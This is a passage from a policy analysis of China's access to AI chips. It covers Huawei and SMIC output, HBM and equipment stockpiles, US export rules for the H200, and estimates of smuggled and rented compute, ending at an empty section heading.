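Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. For 2025, the US Commerce Department put all of China's output at 200,000 AI chips, and people familiar with Huawei's plans gave a figure of 300,000 to 400,000, according to McGuire. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for Huawei alone. The estimates may differ partly because some include chips made from foreign parts and others don't. For 2026, the study's total matches Huawei's own expectations, as reported by the Wall Street Journal. This lends the total some support, though companies sometimes miss their targets.

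### Huawei's roadmap and a test of ten times more smuggled memory

To estimate what Huawei could sustain without its stockpile, Epoch AI modelled production using only Chinese HBM. It assumed that CXMT would devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. It also assumed a five-month gap between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip. Under these assumptions, Huawei would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

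The study divides the gap in total computing power into two factors, memory supply and computing power per gigabyte. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei's Chinese suppliers can provide and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which makes the total gap nearly 200 to one. By 2028 the memory factor falls to 11, but the per-gigabyte factor rises to 9, so the gap is still about 100 to one. Additional memory helps Huawei less and less because its chips get so little computing power from each gigabyte.

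Epoch AI then supposed that Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as its domestic suppliers provided. Huawei's output would rise from just under 1 million H100e to about 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion even at $15 a gigabyte, and Epoch AI calls smuggling on that scale implausible. Huawei would also need about 11 times as many logic dies, which Epoch AI assumed it would have.

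This is good evidence that smuggled memory would not let Huawei catch Nvidia, but smuggling could still matter. By the same arithmetic, smuggling an amount of memory equal to domestic supply would cost around $4 billion and double Huawei's output. The added output would have about twice the computing power of all the finished chips China had bought legally by April 2025.

Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two generations, the Ascend 960 in 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. SMIC's manufacturing process will improve only modestly in that time, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. The 970 would be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, which was released in late 2024, so Epoch AI puts Huawei about four years behind. Judging by their specifications, Nvidia's best chip in 2027 will be about 17.5 times as powerful as Huawei's.

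Huawei tries to compensate for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its current system links 384 chips, and it plans one with 8,192, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. Larger systems can make better use of weak chips if software keeps the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips, but Huawei hasn't published enough data to show how well its systems perform.

Huawei hopes to eventually stack logic dies on top of one another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030, while Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips in 2028. Under an optimistic assumption about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That is less than a fifth of what Epoch AI forecasts for Nvidia in 2028, but many times what China has today from stockpiled parts.

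### Equipment bought ahead of restrictions

Manufacturing equipment is the longest-lasting kind of stockpile, because a machine can make dies for years, while each die can go into only one chip. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on wafer fabrication equipment in 2024, up 27% in a year. It had bought almost none in 2022, but by 2024 it was the world's fourth-largest customer. Patel and colleagues also raise the possibility that Chinese importers diverted more than $30 billion of equipment to Huawei's network of factories.

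Buyers had time to stockpile equipment because the United States, Japan and the Netherlands don't impose controls at the same time. The United States usually announces new controls first and exempts the other two countries, which have their own rules. They often adopt matching controls about six months later, and sometimes never do. In the meantime, Chinese companies can place rush orders for years' worth of Japanese and Dutch tools. Several important suppliers were getting well over 40% of their revenue from China, according to Patel and colleagues.

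In 2024, CXMT also bought years' worth of manufacturing tools because it expected the US government to put it on a trade blacklist, though the US had still not done so by September 2025. The tools could help it make HBM, but by then it had not yet installed the equipment needed to convert ordinary memory production lines for this. Restrictions on the tools it lacks could therefore still slow it down, despite its stockpile.

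The investment has already increased capacity for logic chips. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates that SMIC's advanced production will grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. Patel and colleagues thought that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its capacity as early as the start of 2026. At that rate, its factories would eventually replace the whole stockpile of TSMC dies.

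However, these machines need constant attention. Engineers from the Dutch company ASML, which makes lithography machines, and from Japan's Tokyo Electron work full-time in Chinese factories, calibrating equipment and changing parts. American toolmakers may not provide such service to China's advanced factories, but Dutch and Japanese ones still can. Some experts believe the machines would stop working within a year without it, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

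ChinaTalk itself doubts that production would stop so quickly. Most of the field engineers are Chinese, and the factories could hire them if their employers left. Spare parts would be harder to replace, but unauthorized suppliers exist, and a Beijing company, RSLaser, might supply replacement lasers for lithography machines. China could also replace some etching and deposition tools with its own. It has no comparable substitute for ASML's lithography machines, so a long shortage of parts for them could do lasting damage, which a stockpile of spare parts would only delay.

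### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in both houses of Congress in April 2026, would target the equipment stockpile directly. Allies would have 150 days to match American controls on selling and servicing tools. If they didn't, the United States would apply its own controls to their equipment through its foreign direct product rules.

The bill's original version would have banned sales of certain lithography and etching equipment to anyone in China. An amendment later removed the blanket ban on one kind of etching tool, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. The bill would also restrict five Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei, SMIC and CXMT, as whole companies rather than factory by factory. Supporters hope this would stop the chipmakers from buying machines for older factories and moving the equipment to advanced ones,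 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*.

The 150 days could become another buying window, only about a month shorter than the usual gap between American and allied controls. The restriction on servicing would be harder to avoid by buying early, because companies can stockpile spare parts but not service visits from engineers. The servicing restriction may therefore be the bill's most important provision for equipment China already owns.

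Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026, which includes a softened MATCH Act. McGuire, a former White House official, told them that the softened act would still ban several critical tools that companies can currently export to China.

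The U.S. bill affecting ASML was not yet law. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Dutch ministers had promised to do everything they could to stop it, and that Senator Ruben Gallego had warned it might need changes and be delayed until the next year. The Dutch have a good deal to lose, since China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue.

A rule aimed at front companies is also on hold. It would extend restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) delays it until 10 January 2027.

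### Buying time or hiding a shortage?

Analysts disagree about whether the stockpiles are helping China build a lasting industry or only making a weak one look productive. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) argues that the stockpiles are hiding a shortage. Every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip up to October 2025 had found TSMC dies and Korean HBM. Forecasts of Chinese production were generally based on models of factory capacity, and IFP thought China might not yet have made Ascend chips in volume.

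The die counts are consistent with this, since Huawei's stock of TSMC dies was large enough to cover everything it shipped in 2024 and 2025. McGuire also points to the Ascend 950, which is weaker than the chip before it, as a sign that SMIC may have made few or none of the earlier dies. IFP cites reported yields of 5% to 20% for Ascend chips, which would give Huawei a reason to prefer TSMC's dies.

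The opposing view is that the stocks supplied China while its factories were learning. Patel and colleagues write that SMIC had overcome its shortage of logic capacity by late 2025, and they expect CXMT to do the same in memory if it can get the manufacturing tools. They want tighter controls because they think China could succeed.

For logic dies, the events of 2026 favour this second view. The 950's die is a new design, so Huawei can't have taken it from the old TSMC stock. If Epoch AI is right that Huawei will make more than a million 950s this year, it needs over 2 million new dies, most of them probably from SMIC. That is production in volume, even though the dies are smaller and the chips less powerful.

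The stockpile of foreign HBM used in the 910Cs is nearly gone, and only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips in the 2026 estimate use Chinese HBM. Huawei can still reach 1.5 million by using slower memory in some chips, but Chinese suppliers are not yet ready to replace the foreign stockpile for chips that need HBM.

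## Buying older or weaker chips that the rules allow

Chinese companies can also add computing power with lagging hardware, the older or weaker foreign chips that American rules still allow. Some are versions that Nvidia weakened to satisfy the rules, such as the A800, H800 and H20. Others are former market leaders, of which the H200 is the main example so far.

### What each chip offers

| Chip | Type | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Approximate price | Release |
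|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Redesign | 4,992 | 2,000 | $10,000 | Late 2022 |
| H800 | Redesign | 15,832 | 3,350 | $30,000 | Early 2023 |
| H20 | Redesign | 2,368 | 4,000 | $12,000 | Early 2024 |
| B30A | Proposed redesign | 28,000–30,000 | 4,000 | Half the B300's | Not approved |
| H200 | Old flagship | 15,832 | 4,800 | $27,000 | 2024 |
| B300 | Banned flagship | 56,000 | 8,000 | $55,000 | 2025 |

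The prices are approximate because Nvidia doesn't usually publish them and large customers negotiate their own. The H200 figure is the price Chinese buyers were reportedly offered. The B300 figure is calculated from ratios that Del Sozzo and colleagues report, which make a B300 about 4.6 times as expensive as an H20.

Nvidia planned the B30A in 2025 as a much stronger successor to the H20. A B300 has two processor dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, while the B30A would have had one die and four stacks. It would have offered half the B300's performance for about half the price, so a customer could make up the difference by buying twice as many. IFP estimated that a training cluster built from B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful one built from B300s.

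Unlike Nvidia's earlier redesigns, the B30A needed an exception from the government. IFP calculated that it exceeded the export thresholds by more than 18 times. In August 2025 President Trump suggested that he might allow a Blackwell chip with 30% to 50% of its performance removed. By November his administration had decided against it, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025).

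A month later Trump allowed the H200 instead. It has the same logic die as the H100 but newer memory, in six stacks rather than five. According to IFP, it has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's Ascend 910C. Huawei plans to match the H200 in the last quarter of 2027 at the earliest.

### How far behind the best legal chip is

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the B300 has 23.6 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20, the best Nvidia chip China could buy under the 2025 rules. Allowing the H200 cut that gap to 3.54 times. The gap in TPP per dollar fell from 5.16 times to 2.57 times, so Chinese buyers could get about twice as much performance for the same money.

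The study finds the same 3.54-fold gap under the original 2022 rule. That rule let through the H800, which has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H200. The H200 decision therefore restored the early 2023 limit on each chip's arithmetic speed, but also allowed full-speed links and better memory.

These ratios depend on how many bits each number has. The B300 gets its highest score on 4-bit numbers, which the H200's arithmetic units can't process directly. According to IFP, the B300 performs three times as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 8 bits. If all three chips use 8-bit numbers, the B300's score falls from 3.54 to about 2.4 times the H200's, and from 23.6 to about 16 times the H20's.

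The smaller figures were probably more accurate for training when Washington made its decision. In December 2025, IFP knew of no leading AI company that trained large models in a way that benefited from the B300's 4-bit speed, though some were exploring 4-bit inference. If 4-bit training becomes common, the larger figures will be more accurate and the H200 will lose value faster than its age suggests.

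The B300's advantage in TPP per dollar may also be smaller than the study found. The study's ratio of 2.57 implies that an H200 costs roughly $40,000. At the $27,000 offered to Chinese buyers, the ratio would be only about 1.7. Using its own prices and 8-bit performance, IFP found that the H200 provides 70% as much arithmetic per dollar as the B300 and about the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

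IFP estimated that using H200s instead of Blackwell chips adds around 50% to the cost of a whole training cluster. For inference, it found the two roughly equal on many tasks, but Blackwell chips were up to five times better on the tasks that suit them best. Nvidia advertises a thirtyfold advantage, but that figure compares single chips rather than equal spending. It also assumes that only the Blackwell chip runs a 4-bit model, although an H200 can store a model's numbers in 4 bits and calculate in 8.

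A Chinese developer with H200s would thus mainly have to spend more money, and IFP expected the state to cover part of the extra cost. But this only works if the developer can get enough chips, so limits on quantity matter more than limits on speed.

### The January 2026 rule

The H200 rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. It also attached conditions, which IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) examines. Exports to China can't exceed half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. The exporter must also certify that its sales won't leave American customers with fewer chips or longer waits, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make chips for them.

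The US government collects a 25% tariff on H200 chips sold to China. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia has to bring them into the United States, where the tariff applies, before shipping them on.

IFP used past sales to estimate that the volume limit would allow between 787,000 and one million H200s. The limit would probably work more like a one-time allotment than an annual quota, because it depends on American purchases and American customers had mostly stopped buying H200s. Nvidia's sales of H100s and H200s outside China peaked at 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 and fell to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025.

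At the upper end, the allotment has more than twice the computing power of all the finished chips that China bought legally up to April 2025. IFP says it would also be about four times what China could manufacture in 2026, but that assumes Chinese output of only around 250,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates about 870,000 H100e for Huawei alone, including chips made with stockpiled foreign memory. On that estimate, a million H200s would still slightly more than double the year's supply of new chips.

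The certification could have blocked many of these sales if officials had applied it strictly. IFP found only weak public evidence that selling the 700,000 H200s Nvidia already had in stock would deprive American customers. But making new H200s uses memory, packaging and factory time that could otherwise go to newer chips. IFP calculated that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s, in which case American customers would lose 1.7 times as much processing power as China gained.

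Nvidia has faced this trade-off in practice. It made about 250,000 more H200s in early 2026. Then, while waiting for China to approve imports, it stopped production and moved the capacity to its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin. However, the rule doesn't specify how officials should test for this kind of diversion, and much of the evidence they would need is in private contracts.

### How many H200s reached China

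By May, Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, but few chips shipped at first. The first H200s had shipped by late August, but Nvidia's forecast for the quarter still included no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

The forecast was wrong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). But when Colette Kress announced the figure on 17 November, she said the company was no longer shipping these products to China. Kress had become interim chief executive a week earlier, after Jensen Huang resigned. She didn't explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

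Nvidia didn't say how many chips it had sold. At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion in revenue would mean about 89,000 H200s. The true number could be lower if the revenue includes complete servers or networking equipment.

| Figure | H200s |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's quarterly revenue divided by $27,000 | 89,000 |
| About 10,000 for each of the ten approved companies | 100,000 |
| Total that Beijing was reportedly willing to approve | Under 200,000 |
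| Chips waiting in Hong Kong | 600,000 |
| American volume limit, as IFP estimates it | 787,000 to 1 million |

The figure of 10,000 chips per company comes from a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), in which a source said "several" large internet companies had each received about that many. If all ten approved buyers had received that many, the total would be close to what Nvidia's revenue implies. If only four had, about 50,000 chips would have gone to other customers or not yet reached the mainland.

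The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion at the same price, nearly seven times the revenue that Nvidia reported. Nvidia probably hasn't yet recorded most of them as sales to China, perhaps because it or its partners still own them. The number is plausible, since Nvidia had made or stockpiled about 950,000 H200s by March, but it comes from two anonymous sources.

US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes, so anyone who legally sent H200s there needed an American licence first. If the chips there are licensed, Chinese import approval is the main thing keeping them from mainland data centres.

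China has probably gained a little under 90,000 H100e from the legal H200 trade, about a fifth of what it got from all its earlier legal purchases of finished chips. Releasing the Hong Kong stock would add 600,000 H100e, more than all those purchases combined, without any new shipment from Nvidia.

### Why Beijing held the chips back

Beijing restricted other American chips before it restricted the H200. In 2025 Washington began to license the H20 again, but Chinese regulators barred companies from buying it, along with the RTX Pro 6000D, another weakened Nvidia chip. IFP expected those restrictions to be short-lived because Chinese factories couldn't meet demand. A year later, Beijing was still limiting imports of the H200, a much better chip.

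China hasn't banned the H200 outright. In July 2026, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers for training, according to AsiaOne's summary of a report in The Information. The officials wanted the companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference. This division suits what Chinese suppliers can make, since Huawei's highest-volume chip of 2026 is designed for part of the inference process. It also reserves the fastest-growing use of AI chips for domestic chipmakers.

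Chinese companies want more chips than they are getting. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s was selling unofficially in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, about three times its price a year earlier. That is roughly $110,000 per chip with the rest of the server included, or four times the price Nvidia was reportedly offering for the chip alone. Servers with banned Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

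Some of this demand has moved to a weaker product, the RTX PRO 5500 graphics card. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of these cards at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Nvidia designed the card for professional desktop computers, but it is among the most powerful Nvidia products that Chinese customers can still buy. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that the three companies want it mainly for inference.

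A year earlier, Chinese companies had shown little interest in a similar card, the RTX 6000D, because they hoped the US government would allow something better. Their orders for the new card suggest they have lost much of that hope.

The three companies won't get most of the cards they have ordered. One source said Nvidia had told its partners to expect 5% to 10% of what they requested, or about 150,000 to 300,000 cards for the three companies. Another said Nvidia could make at most three million for the whole world in 2027, while Chinese orders alone had passed six million. Even if each card were as powerful as an A100, 300,000 of them would add less than 100,000 H100e. Deliveries should begin in early 2027, unless Beijing blocks this card too.

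### Fixed and moving thresholds

The 2023 thresholds are fixed numbers, so the best legal chip falls further behind each time Nvidia releases a better one. A moving threshold would rise with the technology, for example by allowing any chip that is two generations old or has less than a third of the best chip's performance. The H200 decision raised the limit once but doesn't require officials to raise it again.

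A simple projection shows how much this choice matters. If TPP doubles every 1.43 years, the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit speed, a fixed threshold produces this gap after t years:

gap = starting gap × 2^(t ÷ 1.43)

At that rate, the H200's 3.54-fold disadvantage equals about 2.6 years of progress. The table compares a limit fixed at the H20 or the H200 with one that always stays 2.6 years behind the best chip.

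| Years after January 2026 | Fixed at the H20 | Fixed at the H200 | Always 2.6 years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 38 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 101 | 15 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 266 | 40 | 3.5 |

A limit fixed at the H200 would be looser than the old H20 limit for now, but after four years it would be about as strict as the H20 limit was in January 2026. The moving limit would never become stricter. If China could buy half as many chips as the United States under either policy, it would add about one-seventh as much computing power as the United States each year under the moving limit, but about one-eightieth as much by the fifth year under the fixed limit.

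Real gaps grow less smoothly than the trend. When the H20 went on sale in early 2024, the H100 had 6.7 times its TPP. The B300 raised that ratio to 23.6 in less than two years, which was faster than the trend because the B300 could process 4-bit numbers. If chip progress slows or new number formats stop helping, the gap between the fixed limits and the newest chips will widen more gradually than the table suggests.

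A fixed limit also does less to restrict inference, because memory bandwidth improves more slowly than arithmetic speed. The newest chips' bandwidth advantage over the H200, now 1.7-fold with the B300, would grow to a little under fivefold in five years, compared with fortyfold for arithmetic. At the study's growth rate of 41% a year, the gap in performance per dollar would grow from 2.57-fold to about 14-fold, or less if H200s become cheaper as they age.

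Nvidia could loosen a rule that counts in generations just by releasing chips more often. The company used to release a new generation every two or three years, but IFP says it now does so roughly once a year. A chip two generations old is therefore only about two years behind, down from four to six. On the same growth trend, that would shrink the performance gap from at least sevenfold to 2.6-fold. Setting the limit as a share of the best chip's performance would avoid this problem.

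Whether the limit is fixed or moving also affects Nvidia's ability to compete in China. Huawei's 910C already has about five times the H20's peak arithmetic speed, and Huawei will match the H200 within a few years if it keeps to its roadmap. A fixed limit eventually leaves Nvidia with little that Chinese buyers would want. A moving limit could keep Nvidia's legal chips ahead of Huawei's, which would help Nvidia retain customers but also continue to give China better chips.

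### Do chip sales keep China dependent?

Nvidia argues that the United States benefits from keeping Chinese customers. When Nvidia can't sell to a Chinese company, Huawei may get the order, which would bring it money for research and a customer whose engineers help improve its software. With a large enough home market, Huawei could eventually compete with Nvidia in other countries. Huang has said the restrictions cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese data-centre market from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. He called giving up that market "a disservice to our country" in an April 2026 interview quoted by Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had defended H20 sales on similar grounds in 2025.

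This argument has some historical support. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Britain restricted exports of textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, but the technology still spread to the United States and continental Europe. They expect chip controls to make computing power harder and more expensive for rivals to obtain in the short term, but they doubt the resulting gap will last.

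Beijing's behaviour may be better evidence. To reduce reliance on American technology, it has kept hundreds of thousands of useful chips from companies that badly want them. Chinese officials evidently think unlimited imports would hurt their own chipmakers, much as Nvidia says.

Opponents of the sales reply that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, so an imported chip adds to China's total instead of replacing a Huawei chip. IFP also argues that Beijing will protect Huawei's market whatever Washington does, by requiring some buyers to use Chinese chips and keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure. If so, American sales give China more computing power now and do little to slow its chipmakers.

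*The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China* collects views from experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In it, McGuire considered exports of three million H200s in 2026 possible, based on the share of Nvidia's revenue that used to come from China. That would at least triple the computing power China could add from domestic production. He thought the exports could help Chinese developers catch up with the leading American ones and let China build data centres abroad that compete with American cloud companies.

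IFP's scenarios also show H200 sales shrinking the American advantage. With no exports or smuggling, IFP expected the United States to gain 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026, depending on how much developers use 4-bit arithmetic. With unlimited H200 sales, that would fall to 1.3 to 4 times as much if developers used 8-bit arithmetic, or 2.1 to 6.7 times if American companies made full use of 4-bit arithmetic.

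Actual sales were far below these scenarios. McGuire's figure of three million chips is more than 30 times the number that Nvidia's revenue implies, and even the January rule would have allowed at most a third of McGuire's figure. Both sides assumed that China would buy roughly as many chips as Washington allowed. Michael Horowitz, another of the CFR experts, came closer to what happened when he noted early signs that Beijing might reject the H200, as it had the H20.

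The argument that sales add computing power is stronger for 2026. Huawei has been more productive than IFP expected, but the unofficial price of H200 servers has tripled, which suggests that Chinese companies are still very short of chips. An extra H200 would probably have gone to a company that couldn't get enough chips of any kind, and taken few or no sales from Huawei.

The dependence argument could become stronger if Huawei makes more chips than its customers want, because an imported chip might then replace a Huawei chip. But Beijing could respond by restricting imports further. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, the third CFR expert, argues that China buys American chips to learn from them while it works towards no longer needing them. China's treatment of the H200 fits that description. It has let in limited numbers for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and tried to keep inference for domestic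 suppliers.

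## Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad

Smuggling and renting time in foreign data centres both give Chinese companies access to current chips that they can't legally import. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that these two routes probably supply almost half of China's AI compute.

A smuggled chip adds to China's stock until it breaks or becomes obsolete. Nvidia won't service it, and it is unclear how well other engineers can service it, according to ChinaTalk. The owner of a rented chip can end the contract, or the owner's government can force it to end. The renter then keeps only the work it has already done, including any model it has trained.

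### Counting smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two separate estimates, one of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and one of chips on sale inside China. The two should roughly agree, because nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages.

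The first estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, were diverted or went missing. Two cases make up nearly 90% of the computing power. Employees of the American server maker Supermicro allegedly diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers (141,000 H100e), and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, allegedly had chips missing from its data centres (111,000 H100e). Epoch AI reduces these figures because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors specified only $510 million of servers that reached China, though they alleged that most of the rest did too.

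Epoch AI then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that the known cases are a quarter of the total, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The estimate depends heavily on that guess, as a simplified version of the calculation shows. If three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others reached China, they would total about 190,000 H100e. Subtracting a fifth for inaccurate reporting leaves about 150,000. If that is a quarter of all smuggling, the total is around 600,000, fairly close to the 530,000 from Epoch AI's full simulation. But if the known cases are 80% of all smuggling, the total falls to 190,000, and if they are 10%, it rises to 1.5 million. Those figures are close to the ends of the study's range for this estimate, 180,000 to 1.6 million.

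The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Selling controlled chips is legal in China, so dealers advertise, and American newspapers found 70 to 100 of them in the summer of 2024. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers that year, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It raises the upper limit during the H20 ban in 2025, when one dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips. After an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers, this method gives 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

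Epoch AI gives the first estimate more weight, but the combined figure of 660,000 is closer to the second. This is because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and averaging them pulls the middle of the result upward. Averaging also narrows the range, perhaps too much, since both estimates probably count some of the same chips.

In 2025, a company that wanted to train models could save money by buying smuggled chips instead of legal H20s. The Supermicro servers cost about $18,000 per H100e at the manufacturer's price, and Epoch AI says resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times as high, or $27,000 to $36,000. The H20 cost $80,000 per H100e. The saving may not have lasted into 2026, when unofficial prices rose steeply.

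### Why the estimates differ

ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e builds on an earlier estimate for 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, and adds a simulation for 2025. Epoch AI also borrowed much of its dealer method from CNAS, so the three estimates are not independent.

| Smuggled in 2024 and 2025 | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 378,000 | 466,000 |
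| Average H100e per chip | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Total H100e | 452,000 | 663,000 |
| 90% range | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

About half of the gap between Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates comes from the number of chips, and half from the computing power per chip. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, while ChinaTalk assumes a larger share of H100s. The evidence favours Epoch AI's assumption, because both the Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times' reporting from the Chinese market describe large numbers of Blackwell chips.

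Either figure could change with the next indictment. ChinaTalk's simulated estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e because of the Supermicro case, once it became public.

SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports a much larger quantity, with more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. Grunewald says the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case would need over 100 megawatts. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts is roughly 2 million H100e at most. If all the chips were H100s, which need around 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling, there would be about 1.1 million of them.

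SemiAnalysis relies heavily on private data, but its public argument uses trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China. Some mismatch is normal, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them. If a Taiwanese server passes through Malaysia, China counts it as an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan doesn't count it as an export to China.

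The category also includes ordinary, legal servers. However, servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, and eight B300s alone cost about $440,000. The average rose sharply in 2026, and Nanos and colleagues estimate that year's suspicious trade at $11 billion or more.

At the Supermicro case's prices, $11 billion would buy roughly 620,000 H100e. Adding that to Epoch AI's total for 2024 and 2025 gives about 1.3 million, within the range that 1.5 gigawatts implies. The two estimates may disagree less than they seem to, because Epoch AI's ends with 2025 and SemiAnalysis's runs through most of 2026. But the price evidence is indirect and doesn't show which chips were in the servers.

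Shipping records that identify the chips capture very little of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth a total of $13.4 million. That is about 0.5% of the value in the Supermicro case.

### Why renting was legal

Export controls traditionally apply when goods, software or technical information leave a country, but a customer who rents a remote computer receives none of these. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

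The controls mainly restricted who owned the chips. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips are going elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this in May. ByteDance could not buy Blackwell chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent them there from a non-Chinese company.

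ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use the equivalent of about 1.03 million H100 chips by renting abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It added up known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and scaled up the total to account for those it had missed. The largest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle built with ByteDance. ChinaTalk asked the four biggest American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would answer.

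That missing share matters because King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, expects China to own less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026. At 5%, every 1% of American compute that Chinese companies rent adds 20% to what China has, and 3% adds 60%. A small error in estimating how much they rent therefore causes a large error in estimating China's total.

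How useful rented chips are for training is also unclear. Their distance from the developer seems unlikely to be a serious obstacle, because chips training a model exchange data mainly with one another inside the data centre. ChinaTalk, however, doubts that Chinese developers can use them for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger problem than distance.

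### Megaspeed

Megaspeed rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Between 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 chips worth at least $4.6 billion. That is more than all the H200s China has received under American licences, which Grunewald estimated at about 40,000 in early November. Nvidia's later sales figures imply 89,000.

The rental was legal only if Megaspeed was not a Chinese company, and the evidence on that is mixed. Megaspeed reportedly borrowed money from Alibaba, using its Malaysian business as collateral. Reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees.

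The smuggling allegation is based on an audit of Megaspeed's chips that the American government asked Nvidia to carry out in late 2025. Nvidia found about 86,000 chips but could not find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited also denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. Nvidia later said it had visited more of the company's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many were in those warehouses. Jensen Huang went further and said Nvidia had "counted every one".

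Epoch AI's estimate predates Nvidia's statement and is too high if Nvidia is right. In the simplified calculation above, removing Megaspeed reduces the total by about 30%. But Grunewald cites a newer report alleging that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. The claim comes from two people who know her, and it is unclear how many of these chips Megaspeed had bought.

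### The November 2026 rule

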